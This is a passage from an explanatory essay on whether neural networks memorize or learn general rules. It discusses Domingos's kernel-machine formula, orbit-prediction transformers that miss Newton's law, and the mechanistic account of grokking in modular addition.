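There is one term for each training example xᵢ. L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on that example with respect to the model's output for it. The product of the two gradients is large if the parameter changes that move the output for xᵢ also move the output for x. Adding up all the steps gives

y(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Here b is the output before training, K is the product of the gradients, summed over training, and aᵢ is a weighted average of −L′ᵢ. A model of this form is called a kernel machine. Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares each new input with it.

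A very small model shows why this does not settle the question. Suppose the model computes y = wx, starts with w = 0, and is trained with squared error on two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Training ends at w = 2, so the model outputs 20 for the input 10. The formula assigns 4 of this to the first example and 16 to the second. The output is a sum over the training examples, but it is also the result of doubling, a rule that works for every number, including those far from the training data.

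If the model instead has a separate parameter for each possible input, learning the answer for 1 or 2 changes nothing else. The gradients for different inputs share no parameters, so K is zero and the output for 10 stays at its starting value of 0. The same formula describes this lookup table as accurately as it describes the doubling rule, so we can't tell which of the two we have just from knowing that an output depends on training examples. The same problem arises with the slope questions that Ruis and colleagues studied, because the documents that influenced the answers taught a procedure.

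The formula also uses a different kind of similarity from the one a near-duplicate search measures. Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave are close in terms of gradients, however far apart they are as inputs.

Other researchers have objected that the result does not quite describe a kernel machine. In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights aᵢ and the constant b are the same for every input, but in this formula they depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They note that the rate at which the network's output changes at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, but the finished network is not. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, add that the proof assumes infinitely small training steps and that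 real steps are large enough to cause significant errors. They derive an exact version for classifiers, which uses the parameters recorded at every step and requires the untrained network to give the same output for all inputs.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the training methods developers use. The extended formula describes the expected output, with an error that shrinks as the training steps get smaller. The paper presents prediction as retrieving and combining stored features. One can describe the doubling model this way too, but there "retrieval" just means multiplying by 2.

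Courtois and colleagues also found that their networks extrapolated perfectly on the simplest tasks but failed at the harder task of recovering a shape from its boundary. The formula applies in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts new cases well has learned the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems that were not in its training data, with an R² above 0.9999.

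They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already used the law should need only a few examples, but this model predicted poorly after training on 1% of the forces in our solar system.

In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them sensible. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same program found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the program was not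 the cause of the bad formulas.

The model predicted new orbits very accurately, so it passes any test of novelty and of success at its original task. It did not need the force law for that task, since Kepler could also predict orbits without one. The researchers saw something similar with models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When these models were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal next moves as the real ones.

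Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the orbit model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made long predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the model received, then measured how accurately a linear formula could recover different quantities from its internal activations.

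| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, when given 100 positions, and the force, as Newton did, when given two. The Keplerian network predicted better over long periods, so someone who judged understanding by accuracy alone would have preferred it, even though it represented the force less precisely.

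These measurements show what information a network contains but do not prove that it uses that information. All the simulated planets orbited the same sun, so the experiment cannot show whether a network can learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the governing law will generalize to radically different situations. One could test this by giving a planet a sudden push. A network that predicts from the last two positions should soon be accurate again, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 should make errors until all 100 come from after the push.

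### A general algorithm inside a network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that did learn a general method, a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 wraps round from 150 to 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

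The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number a as an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the angles for a and b using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single value of w, some wrong answers would score 0.998 of the maximum. The network uses five values, and because each one has different close rivals, the correct answer stands out when the network adds up the scores.

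The researchers also tested this account by removing frequencies. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they removed the five that correspond to these values of w, but performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar mechanism in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

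A search of the training data could not have revealed any of this, because the data stayed the same as the network went from reproducing memorized answers to adding. The search would also have found close matches for about 30% of the unseen pairs, because their mirror images are in the training set (50 + 100 for 100 + 50, for example). Those matches would wrongly suggest that the network depended on stored answers. Test accuracy does eventually reveal the change, but the researchers could see the general mechanism forming before accuracy jumped, while the memorized answers were still interfering with it.

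### What evidence about process adds

Suppose a model solves a set of problems, and three explanations are equally likely: it stored the answers, it combines stored parts in ways that work only for familiar kinds of problem, or it applies a general method. A thorough search that finds no duplicates nearly eliminates the first explanation but leaves the other two at about 50% each, because either would let the model produce new answers. Now suppose researchers rename everything in the problems, and a model with a general method would pass this test 90% of the time, while one that combines familiar parts would pass 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it uses a general method rises to 90%. Removing the supposed mechanism from the network, as Nanda and colleagues did, can provide even stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model needs that mechanism.

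Evidence about how a network reaches its answers can also be wrong. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how researchers proposed one algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations. A later team found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions. Even for addition alone, changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different method, so a finding about one network may not hold for another.

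Researchers can also overlook an algorithm because they use the wrong tool. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a much messier method than those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed messy because they had been analysed with a transform suited to addition. The networks use discrete logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁶, which is 1. Failing to find an algorithm inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none, just as failing to find a near-duplicate with a low-recall search is weak evidence that none exists.

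Finding a general method does not show that the network understands why the method works. A person who understood the method of adding angles could adapt it to a clock with 200 hours, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied cannot even take the number 150 as an input.
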